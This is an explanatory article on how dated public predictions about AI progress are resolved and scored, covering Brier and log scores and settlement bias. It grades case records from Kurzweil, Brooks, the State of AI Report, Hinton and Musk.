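# Dated public predictions about AI progress and danger, scored against what happened

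## How a dated prediction is settled and scored

A dated prediction about artificial intelligence (AI) is a public statement that AI systems will, or will not, do a particular thing by a stated time. Researchers were making them in the 1950s, and since the 2000s scientists, company leaders, critics, survey respondents and trained forecasters have added many more. Some are about what AI would be able to do, and others are about the harm it would cause. Many of the dates have passed, so anyone can compare the predictions with what happened. The comparison is of historical interest, but it is also useful now because many of the same people are still making predictions, some of them predicting catastrophe. A track record is one of the few things an outsider can use to decide whom to believe.

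The predictions include interview remarks, blog posts, bets, survey answers and probabilities on forecasting websites, and some are far easier to grade than others. Many refer to a benchmark or a time horizon. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, with length measured by the time a skilled human would need.

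### What makes a claim checkable

Forecasters call the settling of a prediction its resolution, and the rules they fix beforehand the resolution criteria. The criteria have to supply a date, an observable event or quantity, and a rule for who decides. Metaculus, an online platform where thousands of volunteers forecast future events, compares them to a legal contract, because if two careful readers understand a question differently, one of them will probably get a poor score through no fault of their own. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a "clairvoyance test", which the platform credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could say definitely whether the event happened. One of the platform's examples of a question that has trouble passing is whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its human creators did not supply,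 since even a clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as a goal.

Whether a prediction counts as correct can depend on its wording. One example is the claim "AI will solve one of the great problems of mathematics by the end of 2026". On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Some journalists gave AI the credit, as in Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026). But according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the search himself and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Someone who made the claim can reasonably count it as correct, while someone who bet against it can reasonably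 answer that a mathematician solved the problem with AI's help.

A precise version would be "By 31 December 2026 the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops proof-checking software, will endorse a proof of a Millennium Prize Problem to which an AI system contributed." That came true on 21 November, and scoring it doesn't require deciding who deserves the credit. If the prediction had instead been that "the Clay Mathematics Institute will pay out the $1 million prize" by the same date, it would be on track to resolve No. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the institute is withholding the money until mathematicians understand the proof and it has gained broad acceptance. Two precise predictions about the same proof can therefore be scored in opposite ways.

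More modest predictions can also be ambiguous. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example of whether the robotaxi company Waymo will "expand" to London. "Expand" could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and these happen months apart. Even a date and a price may not make a prediction clear. Rethink Priorities' *types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell cultured meat for less than $100. Near the end of 2021, it was still unclear what "regularly" or "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to settle the bet.

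Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, called vagueness a survival skill of prominent pundits, who describe a vivid scenario without giving a likelihood or a time frame. Even careful platforms have some questions they cannot settle. Metaculus staff mark a question "ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and "annulled" when the facts are clear but the question did not provide for them. Such questions get no score, so they drop out of the track record.

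### Scoring probabilities

A forecaster who says "70%" allows for both outcomes, so a fair grade has to come from many questions together. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies: of the things to which a forecaster gives 70%, about 70% should happen. Discrimination is how well the forecaster gives higher probabilities to what happens than to what does not. (Meteorologists often call discrimination "resolution", which has nothing to do with the resolution of a question.)

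The commonest score combines the two. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a measure that would not tempt forecasters to hedge or play the system, and Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the squared gap between probability and outcome, averaged over all the forecasts. For yes-or-no questions the modern form is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

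where N is the number of questions, p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores exactly 0.25. The 1950 version added up the errors on "rain" and on "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives figures twice as large. Some researchers still use it, and a reader who compares scores across papers has to check which version is in play.

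In an invented example, three people forecast the same ten questions, and six of the ten events happen. The first person says 90% to everything. Her six hits add 0.01 each and her four misses add 0.81 each, for a total of 3.30 and an average, or Brier score, of 0.33. She would have done better by saying 50% throughout, which scores 0.25. The second says 60% to everything and scores 0.24. He is perfectly calibrated, since 60% of the events happened, but his forecasts don't show which events were more likely. The third says 80% for the six events that happen and 20% for the four that don't, and scores 0.04.

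The score splits into parts that explain these results. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, review the standard split:

Brier score = base-rate term + miscalibration − discrimination

The base rate, b, is the share of all forecast events that happened, here 0.6, and the base-rate term is b(1 − b). The other two terms come from grouping the forecasts by stated probability. Miscalibration is the average, weighted by group size, of the squared difference between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Discrimination is the same weighted average of the squared difference between that share and the base rate.

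| Forecast | Base-rate term | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to all ten | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.33 | −0.98 |
| 60% to all ten | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | −0.67 |
| 80% to the six, 20% to the four | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.04 | −0.22 |

The best forecaster of the three is slightly miscalibrated. Everything she called 80% likely happened, so she should have been more confident. Miscalibration is a less serious fault than poor discrimination. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that a statistician can correct miscalibration afterwards, but that doing so doesn't improve discrimination. Lowering all the 90% forecasts to 60% reduces their score to 0.24, and further recalibration can't reduce it. Changing the best forecaster's 80% and 20% forecasts to 100% and 0% reduces her score to zero.

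Calibration alone can therefore be nearly worthless. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical conclave of 100 cardinals, with a separate question on whether each will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated but knows nothing about the Church. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. Her forecast is more useful, although her calibration is worse. Her Brier score is only slightly better, at 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 (lower is better).

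A Brier score means little without the score that an ignorant forecaster would have got on the same questions. That forecaster would get about 0.01 on the conclave and 0.24 on the ten questions above, because the base-rate term depends only on the questions and is the same for everyone who answers them. In a mixed set, the evenly balanced questions affect the average much more than the others do. Paleka and colleagues give an example with fifty evenly balanced questions and fifty about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster with perfect foresight on the rare events and no skill on the balanced questions averages about 0.125. One with moderate skill on the balanced questions and none on the rare events averages about 0.10, which looks better. This matters for AI because the most serious warnings concern events that most forecasters think unlikely.

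The log score penalizes errors about rare events more heavily than the Brier score does. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so 0 is perfect and lower numbers are worse. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* compares a forecast of 99% with one of 99.9%. The 99.9% forecast scores 0.009 higher if the event happens, but −6.9 instead of −4.6 if it does not. A forecast of 0% for something that happens gets a log score of minus infinity. Its Brier score is 1, barely worse than the 0.98 for a forecast of 1%.

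Both scores are "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best result on average by stating what they believe. Some sensible-looking scores are not proper, such as one equal to the probability given to the actual outcome. Under that score, a forecaster asked whether a fair die will show a six would average 0.72 by honestly saying 17%, but a better 0.80 by saying 5%.

### Claims without probabilities, and claims about quantities

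Most public claims about AI carry no probability, so graders usually mark them as hits, partial hits or misses. The annual State of AI Report, a review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. It counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025. That is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if partial hits get half credit, so the treatment of partial hits alone moves the result by nine points, and the forecasters themselves decide which predictions were partial hits. A hit rate also doesn't account for difficulty, so someone who predicts every year that nothing unusual will happen can score very well.

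Many of the report's misses were errors of timing. In 2023 it predicted that some group would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. It had to grade that prediction a miss, though the event happened later. For this reason, some graders prefer to record how many years early or late a prediction was, and scenarios that describe a whole course of events can be graded on pace. An error in years can't be measured exactly until the event happens. If a prediction for 2020 has not come true by 2026, we know only that it was at least six years too early.

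Readers can infer probabilities from ordinary prose, though this takes some work. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (2012), Lehner, Michelson and colleagues gave 14 political forecasting documents to several readers, who wrote down the probability that the text seemed to convey for each of 237 events. Other people, who had not seen the documents, then judged whether each event had occurred, on a five-step scale from true to false. When two of these judges both gave a firm verdict, they agreed 79% of the time. The documents were fairly well calibrated, with an average gap of 0.11 between the inferred probabilities and how often the events occurred. But they discriminated poorly between events that happened, which had an average probability of 0.74, and events that did not, which had an average of 0.52. The method also cannot recover what a writer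 meant. Lehner and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's readings of "likely" ranged from 30% to 80%.

Forecasts of a date or a quantity usually come as a median or an interval. A median forecast is the date or value that the forecaster thinks the outcome is as likely to exceed as not, or, for a group, the middle answer. An interval forecast is a range that the forecaster expects to contain the true value with a stated probability, such as 90%. Over many questions, about half the outcomes should fall on each side of the medians, and about nine in ten should fall inside the 90% intervals. If only half fall inside, the forecaster was badly overconfident. A wide enough interval will always contain the true value, so a good score also has to reward narrowness. Metaculus used the continuous ranked probability score in an analysis of its AI questions. This score is in effect the average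 of the Brier scores for the question "will the value be below x?" over every possible x.

### Which questions settle first

"AI will not do X by 2030" can fail on any day before the deadline. "AI will do X by 2030" can fail only when the deadline arrives. The difference sounds pedantic, but it can badly distort a tally. Suppose that in 2020 an enthusiast named twenty things that AI would do by the end of 2030, and a sceptic denied all twenty. By late 2026 eight have happened. On the questions settled so far the enthusiast has eight out of eight and the sceptic has none. Yet if nothing else on the list happens, the sceptic will finish ahead by twelve to eight. Any count that includes early settlements and leaves out the questions still open will flatter people who expected fast progress, and it will flatter people who expected early harm for the same reason. (Collectors also choose which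 claims to keep in the first place, which brings a separate bias.)

Paleka and colleagues explain the effect with a time traveller. If someone from 2035 asks you to predict whether humanity will find alien life before 2040, you can safely answer yes, because the traveller couldn't yet grade you if the answer were no. They checked published question sets for testing AI models as forecasters and found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one, and at least 10% in another, had answers that could be deduced this way. Their remedy is to keep only questions for which either answer could have been confirmed by now. For predictions with deadlines, that means counting only those whose deadline has passed, and leaving out the others even if they have already come true.

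Live forecasting has a similar problem when a question can settle early in only one direction. For example, the question of whether a new person will walk on the Moon before 2030 can settle early only as Yes, so a forecaster could gain by starting near 100% and lowering the forecast later. Metaculus removes this advantage by averaging each score over the question's whole scheduled life, counting the time after an early settlement as zero.

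### Correlated questions and single events

Fifty settled questions about AI may provide much less evidence than fifty independent ones, because their answers tend to be correlated. If researchers find a better way to train models, questions about mathematics, programming and science exams may all settle Yes in the same year, and a forecaster who was right about the general pace will be right about all of them. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) shows that if m events come in blocks of b perfectly correlated events, they carry as much evidence as m/b independent events, so fifty questions in blocks of ten carry as much evidence as five independent ones.

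Correlation between questions can even make the best forecaster lose. In another of their examples, a hidden coin flip decides whether every event in a set has a 25% chance or a 75% chance. Before the flip, the right forecast for each event is 50%, which scores 0.25 over a long run of events. Somebody who forecasts 75% for every event gets a better score, about 0.19, if the coin falls that way. If one rival forecasts 25% and another 75%, one of them is almost sure to beat the person who correctly said 50%. A competitor who assumed that AI progress would be fast, or slow, is in much the same position as those rivals. Tournament organisers can reduce the effect a little. Metaculus, for example, gives less weight to questions that are highly correlated with others.

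Luck plays a large part in scores even when the questions are uncorrelated. Metaculus simulated its 64 settled yes-or-no questions on AI, assuming that its crowd was perfectly calibrated. In nearly a quarter of the runs, the crowd scored worse than its actual 0.207. The simulation treated the questions as independent, so the true role of luck is probably larger.

Probability forecasts are hardest to score on a single event. Events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so the occurrence of one doesn't show that 10% was wrong. A single outcome can refute a forecast outright only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. It can still favour one forecaster over another. If one said 80% and the other 10%, the event's occurrence favours the first by eight to one, which is some evidence but far from proof. Ten such surprises would be much stronger evidence if the events were independent. If a forecaster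 gives each of ten independent events a 10% chance, the chance that all ten happen is one in ten billion. If the events are perfectly correlated, it is still one in ten.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that forecasters "still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier". If 2035 was their median, it was about nine years too late, but they had still put half their probability on earlier dates. Their score depends on how much of that half they had put on 2026.

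## Lists of dated predictions by single authors

Some people have published long lists of predictions, each with a year, and checked them when those years arrived. These lists are useful because the failures remain on record along with the successes. But they rarely include probabilities, and people often grade their own predictions.

### Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor who worked on text and speech recognition before he became famous as a futurist. He holds that measures of information technology, such as the amount of computation a dollar buys, grow exponentially along smooth curves. He extends these curves to estimate what people will build and when. In a book he wrote in the 1980s, he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains long lists of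 predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. For example, he predicted that by 2009 cars would drive themselves and most routine business transactions would take place between a human and a "virtual personality".

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was not satisfied with the ratings of these predictions he found online. In his blog post *Assessing Kurzweil*, he describes grading ten of the 2009 predictions himself, chosen at random. He found five at least partly true, four at least partly false and one impossible to classify. He then recruited volunteers, because one person's verdict on questions like these isn't very reliable.

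*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reports how nine volunteers graded Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, which Armstrong had split into 172 statements. Each volunteer took the statements in random order, graded as many as they wanted, and marked each one true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. They could mark a statement true if it had come true by 2011, because Kurzweil had obviously chosen 2009 as a round ten years ahead. Of the 531 verdicts, 27% were "true", 15% "weakly true", 14% "weakly false", 32% "false" and 11% "impossible to decide". One volunteer graded all 172 statements, about a third of the verdicts, but giving each volunteer equal weight changed the results by only about one percentage point.

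A separate group of volunteers, on a website called Youtopia, judged the predictions more harshly, rating 30% at least weakly true and 57% at least weakly false. Armstrong and his colleagues give these verdicts less weight because the volunteers did not work in random order.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who published his own year-by-year scenario for AI in 2021. Kurzweil did much worse this time. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, the volunteers judged 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false. His highest-rated prediction was that the human underclass would still be an issue. Many of the false predictions were about virtual reality. Kurzweil had expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images projected through displays at the eye,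 and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch to be widely available.

Kurzweil rates himself far higher. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counts 147 predictions for 2009 and rates 115 (78%) entirely correct, 12 (8%) "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He has quoted the combined figure of 86% ever since, including in a Fortune interview (2017), where he named self-driving cars as one of the misses.

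Lateness explains a little of the gap. Kurzweil rates 8% of his predictions "essentially correct", which mostly means they came true a few years late. He excuses this because his book made predictions for decades, not exact years. In a reply to a critic, reproduced by the Foresight Institute, he pointed to an IBM machine due in 2012 to defend his prediction that a top supercomputer would reach 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. But the volunteers also allowed two years' grace, and they disagree with him mainly about the 78% he calls entirely correct.

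His score depends heavily on how his words are interpreted. He predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he marks this correct because people wore iPods as pins and carried phones in their pockets. He predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he marks this correct by counting music players and cameras as computers. Displays that project images onto the eye existed in 2009, mainly for the military, and he points out that he never said they would be common. Each reading is defensible by itself, but he chooses the generous one every time, and a reader in 1999 who was planning for 2009 would have been badly misled.

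The score also depends on how a grader divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list treats this as two statements, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. Those marks give the passage a score of 50%, even though the only change it predicted did not happen.

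Kurzweil complains that his critics pick out the misses, and some of them do. One listed three accurate predictions and five false ones, leaving out nearly all the rest. The complaint doesn't apply to the volunteers, who covered the whole list. A reader commenting on Armstrong's post raised a better objection: the volunteers may not have known how widely some technologies had spread, and nobody tested whether they did.

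The software engineer Dan Luu put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%, but he used a different list of predictions, from Wikipedia, so his figure isn't directly comparable with the others. Luu thinks Kurzweil rounds evidence up to fit an accelerating curve and keeps the method when its predictions fail. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and that within ten years they would be gaining more than a year annually. Luu found that the actual gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029.

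| Who graded | Target year | Items | At least weakly true | At least weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% (another 12% partially correct) |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

Scores here depend more on who does the grading than on anything else, ranging from 30% to 86% for the same book and the same year. The volunteers are the most credible graders because they had no stake in the answer and the main group worked in random order.

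It is harder to say whether 42% is a good score. Armstrong and his colleagues call it impressive, because many of the predictions were quite specific, and they take it as support for the exponential trends. They think much less of Kurzweil's self-assessment, which they think suggests he doesn't learn from feedback, and they advise readers to trust his model more than his judgement. Dozens of the predictions also follow from the continued growth of computing power, so their successes aren't independent. One reader of Armstrong's post thought that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology and done much better on software such as speech recognition and translation. If so, his record on AI is better than the totals suggest, but nobody seems to have scored those predictions separately.

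Ray Kurzweil's best-known prediction, that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, has not reached its deadline. To pass, the computer must be taken for a human in conversation. Kurzweil has a bet on the prediction with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor.

### Dates for human-level AI

Other writers gave a single date for the arrival of AI that matches or exceeds people's general abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky now warns that such an AI would probably kill everyone, but as a teenager he wanted to create it as soon as possible. In a 1996 essay, *Staring into the Singularity*, he put the singularity, the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence transforms the world, in 2021. By 2001 he was working at the Singularity Institute, which he had co-founded, and expected its AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, but the institute never built such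 an AI. Yudkowsky has since disowned this work and asked readers to treat anything he wrote before about 2002 as written by a different person with the same name.

It's fair to give these dates only a little weight as evidence of his present views, since he was very young when he gave them and has changed his mind about most of the reasoning behind them. They still deserve some weight because they are among the few firm dates he has offered.

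Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has said publicly since about 2009 that there is a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the range of mental tasks people typically can, by 2028. In a 2011 interview with the blogger Alexander Kruel, he gave probabilities of 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. His 50% date was earlier than the medians in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which were 2062 for the AI researchers in Kruel's interviews and 2031 for those working specifically on AGI. Legg's forecast is much easier to score than Yudkowsky's because it gives probabilities for three dates. Only the 2018 date has passed so far, and he was right to give it a low probability. The 2028 forecast may still be hard to score, because people disagree about which mental tasks count and how well a system has to do them.

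Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, studied 257 predictions about AI that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, two researchers for the Singularity Institute, had found by searching literature from 1950 onward. Of these, 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He took the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, the stated year if the predictor gave it a 50% probability, and the median for a group of experts. For predictions about AI slightly below human level or far above it, he used the stated date without adjustment.

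Armstrong's procedure involved a good deal of judgement. AI Impacts, a research group that later cleaned up the data, points out that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same, but that the procedure could place them fifty years apart.

The predicted dates vary widely, with a standard deviation of 26 years after excluding those beyond 2100, so many of these people will have been wrong by decades whenever human-level AI arrives. The data partly support the well-known joke that AI is always twenty years away. About a third of the predicted dates were 16 to 25 years after the prediction, and the pattern was similar among the 15 predictions whose dates had passed by 2012. There was little support for the rival theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictors whose life expectancy Armstrong and Sotala could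 estimate, only 12 gave a date within five years of their expected death.

Predicting something twenty years out is convenient because it makes the predictor's work sound relevant, but the prediction won't be tested until most of their career is over. The clustering of predictions around that distance shows that the predicted date tends to move later as time passes, but it doesn't prove that anyone was being evasive or that the latest predictions are wrong. AI Impacts found that people writing before and after 2000 expected roughly similar waits. The two groups can't both be right, though the later one still could be. The median date in the original collection was 2030.

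Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' dates looked just like everyone else's, rested on a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the two had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than, say, a model or an argument. Kurzweil, Brooks and several others therefore appeared in both groups, depending on whether they had given reasons for a particular prediction. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error, and Armstrong redid part of the analysis with people sorted by occupation.

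| Group | Predicted 10–25 years ahead | Predicted more than 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The first two columns are Armstrong's and the last is from AI Impacts, which had cut the collection to 65 predictions by removing duplicates, survey results and entries that weren't really about general AI. The groups now look quite different, though the last two medians come from only six people each. AGI researchers expected AGI 18 years sooner than other AI researchers did. They may have known more about it, or they may have gone into the field because they were optimists. We can't tell which from the table, and we can't use it to judge accuracy, because almost none of the dates predicted since 2000 had arrived.

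The collection also leaves out people who never published a date. AI Impacts compared it with surveys of similar groups and found that the survey dates were about a decade later. People with a surprising view are more likely to announce it, so anyone who judges the field by its famous predictions will think it expected AI sooner than it did.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks's list is the best known by a sceptic. Brooks is a roboticist who has worked in AI since 1976 and founded several robot companies, one of which has sold tens of millions of household cleaning robots. On 1 January 2018 he posted dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050, when he would be 95. Most have the form "no earlier than" a given year. Some have a "by" date, and a few are marked "not in my lifetime", which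 he defines as not before 2050.

The table gives several of the predictions, with outcomes as Brooks described them in 2026.

| Prediction | Brooks's date | Outcome by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | No earlier than 2025 | Waymo served five in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Far off; he has marked himself right early |
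| Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in one city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo appears to offer this, but with remote human help |
| A major city closes an area to human drivers | No earlier than 2027, by 2031 | No city has seriously considered it, except perhaps Singapore |
| An agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | No earlier than 2023, by 2027 | He counts language models, in 2023 |
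| A laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | No earlier than 2026 | No convincing demonstration |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | No earlier than 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one; marked right early |
| Robots that carry packages from the vehicle into the house | No earlier than 2028 | No plausible demonstration; marked right early |

Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, says that his predictions "held up pretty well" and that he was, if anything, a little too optimistic. That seems right for robots and the spread of driverless cars. Many people in 2018 thought he was a pessimist, and progress has been slower than they expected.

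The form of the predictions helped him, however. "No earlier than 2028" is correct if the thing happens in 2028, in 2090 or never, so it can fail only if progress is fast. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, Brooks (2023) explains that he marks a "no earlier than 2019" prediction entirely accurate if the event did not happen before 2019. Only one of the 18 predictions in his table on cars has a "by" date. It concerns the closing of a city area to human drivers, and he now says it is "in grave danger". The list is good evidence that he was right to reject the most excited claims of 2018, but much weaker evidence that he knew when things would happen.

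Brooks also scores his own predictions, which matters for the one about driverless taxis. He gave 2032 as the earliest date for a service that would take passengers between points of their choice in even part of one major city. To a passenger, Waymo's service looks very much like that, years early. Brooks puts such cases in a category he calls "hemming and hawing", for things that look like the promised achievement but aren't what the companies promised. Waymo's cars can request guidance from remote staff, and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, the cars sent so many requests for confirmation that some of them blocked intersections.

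The services do receive human help, probably more than "driverless" suggested in 2018. But he did not specify in his table how much remote help would disqualify a service, so a neutral judge might well have ruled against him. He relaxes the definition for the prediction about fifty cities by counting services with remote operators, though he expects to be right about that one under either definition.

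Brooks's answer to whether he saw language models coming is "No and yes." He had predicted that an agreed "next big thing" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers had already published the key idea. Language models fit that timing. They took off in 2023, and the paper behind them, *Attention Is All You Need*, dates from June 2017. But he admits that he had no idea the next big thing would be language models. A strict grader would also object that he listed it in his table as "beyond deep learning", which pointed towards a replacement for deep learning. Language models are deep learning, trained on a much larger scale. The section of his review on what he missed in 2018 covers the launch rate of a SpaceX rocket, not language models.

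Brooks also announced in that review that he would drop the long tables during 2026, and has since done so. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he explains that the remaining dates are getting sparse and that many things have gone in directions nobody expected. To clear the tables, he graded seven predictions before their dates, some of them 18 months early. For instance, on the fifty cities, he argues that Waymo might double its reach in 2026 but could not then multiply it by five in 2027. He is very likely right that his prediction will hold, but he has recorded that expectation as a result.

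That leaves 19 predictions open, including five marked "not in my lifetime". Some will be hard to grade. One is that no robot before 2050 will have "any real idea about its own existence", which is too vague to judge even with full knowledge of the future. Brooks will still write a review each January, covering the old predictions as they fall due and five new ones for the decade to 2036. One of the new ones is that robots' dexterity "will remain pathetic compared to human hands". The new predictions have no dates within the decade, and several are vaguer than the old ones. Brooks runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he isn't a disinterested judge of humanoid robots.

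### The State of AI Report and the meaning of a hit rate

The State of AI Report avoids some of these problems by predicting only twelve months ahead. It grades its own predictions, but it never edits their wording and it publishes a one-line reason with each verdict, so readers who disagree can see how it was reached. Of the 69 predictions graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses.

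The authors' discretion matters most in the latest round, the ten predictions from 2025. They marked two as hits, five as partial hits and three as misses, which gives 20% if only full hits count and 45% with half credit for partial hits. They define a partial hit as a prediction that got the direction right but failed a specific condition, such as the size of the event. On a betting site, most of these partial hits would count as wrong.

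In a July 2026 analysis that allowed half credit, the authors scored 75% on predictions about companies and products, 63% on research and 44% on hardware. They scored lowest on geopolitics and investment, at 38% each, but each of those two categories had four predictions, so one more hit would have added 25 points. Several predictions missed because they were too specific about a deal or a company. The authors predicted mergers among chip makers that never closed, and they say their prediction about AI running on Apple's devices had the right trend but the wrong company. They were also too cautious at least once, when they expected investment in humanoid robots to trail off.

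The authors argue that their 48% hit rate shouldn't be compared with a coin flip, because most of their predictions concern unusual events, such as a particular takeover collapsing within the year. That is reasonable, but it can't be checked without probabilities. If an outsider had given each of the 69 predictions a 20% chance, and partial hits count as misses, the outsider's Brier score would be 0.33. With the same 33 hits, the authors would score 0.25 and clearly beat the outsider if they had privately given each prediction 50%, but they would score 0.35 and lose if they had given each one 80%. The record also doesn't show whether the authors were more confident about the predictions that came true than about the ones that failed, so nobody can measure their discrimination.

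A high hit rate can be a sign of easy questions. In his review of futurists, Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, explaining that Caplan mostly makes very conservative predictions and takes the other side of other people's bad bets. Luu gave the software engineer Steve Yegge 50%, but thought Yegge's general picture of the future was quite accurate. Caplan's score shows good judgement about which claims to bet against, but it doesn't show that he sees the future twice as clearly as Yegge.

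The scores for these lists lack a comparison with what other people would have said about the same predictions at the time. Under Armstrong's post on Kurzweil, one reader suggested asking non-experts which of a futurist's new predictions they believed, and then waiting ten years. Another replied that he might already have the data, because he had read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in high school, when it came out, and remembered marking in the margins whether he agreed with each prediction. He thought he had left the book at home when he went to college, and said he would check whether it was still there.

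## Claims by company leaders and famous scientists

The most quoted predictions are single remarks by famous people, usually from a talk or an interview, rather than entries in a list. Nobody agreed on resolution criteria beforehand, so a grader has to work out afterwards what the speaker committed to, and the verdict often depends on that interpretation.

### Geoffrey Hinton on radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto in November 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning would "do better than radiologists", but added that it might take ten.

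AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks well-known claims about AI, lists Hinton's prediction about radiologists as missed. Under its rule, the prediction was right if AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, and wrong if their numbers kept growing. The number of radiologists in the United States grew 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and hospitals still had a shortage. Hinton's fallback deadline of ten years has also passed. A news report of August 2026, linked in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), found that AI had changed radiologists' work but had not replaced them.

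The ledger's rule uses a headcount, which doesn't measure whether software can "do better than radiologists," as Hinton predicted. A fairer test is whether, by November 2021, software could read the full range of scans a radiologist reads, at least as accurately. Hinton was wrong by that test too, because the products then on sale mostly looked for one or two specific problems, such as a bleed in the brain. His advice about training would have been doubtful even if he had been right about the software, because radiologists do more than read scans, and cheaper readings can lead doctors to order more of them.

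### Elon Musk on AI smarter than any human

In a New York Times interview in July 2020, Elon Musk said that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In March 2024, after founding the AI company xAI, he wrote on X that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", meaning by the end of 2025. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), an anonymous blog post, lists his later dates as the end of 2026 for AGI and 2027 for superintelligence.

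Taken literally, "smarter than any single human" means that AI does at least as well as the best person at every kind of mental work. AI clearly fell short of that at the end of 2025. Even in competition mathematics, one of its strongest subjects, Google DeepMind's best system solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, while five teenage contestants solved all six. AI Forecast Ledger marks the claim as missed.

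In the autumn of 2026, AI still didn't seem able to do research on its own. Anthropic and OpenAI were both relying on people to choose research problems and judge the results.

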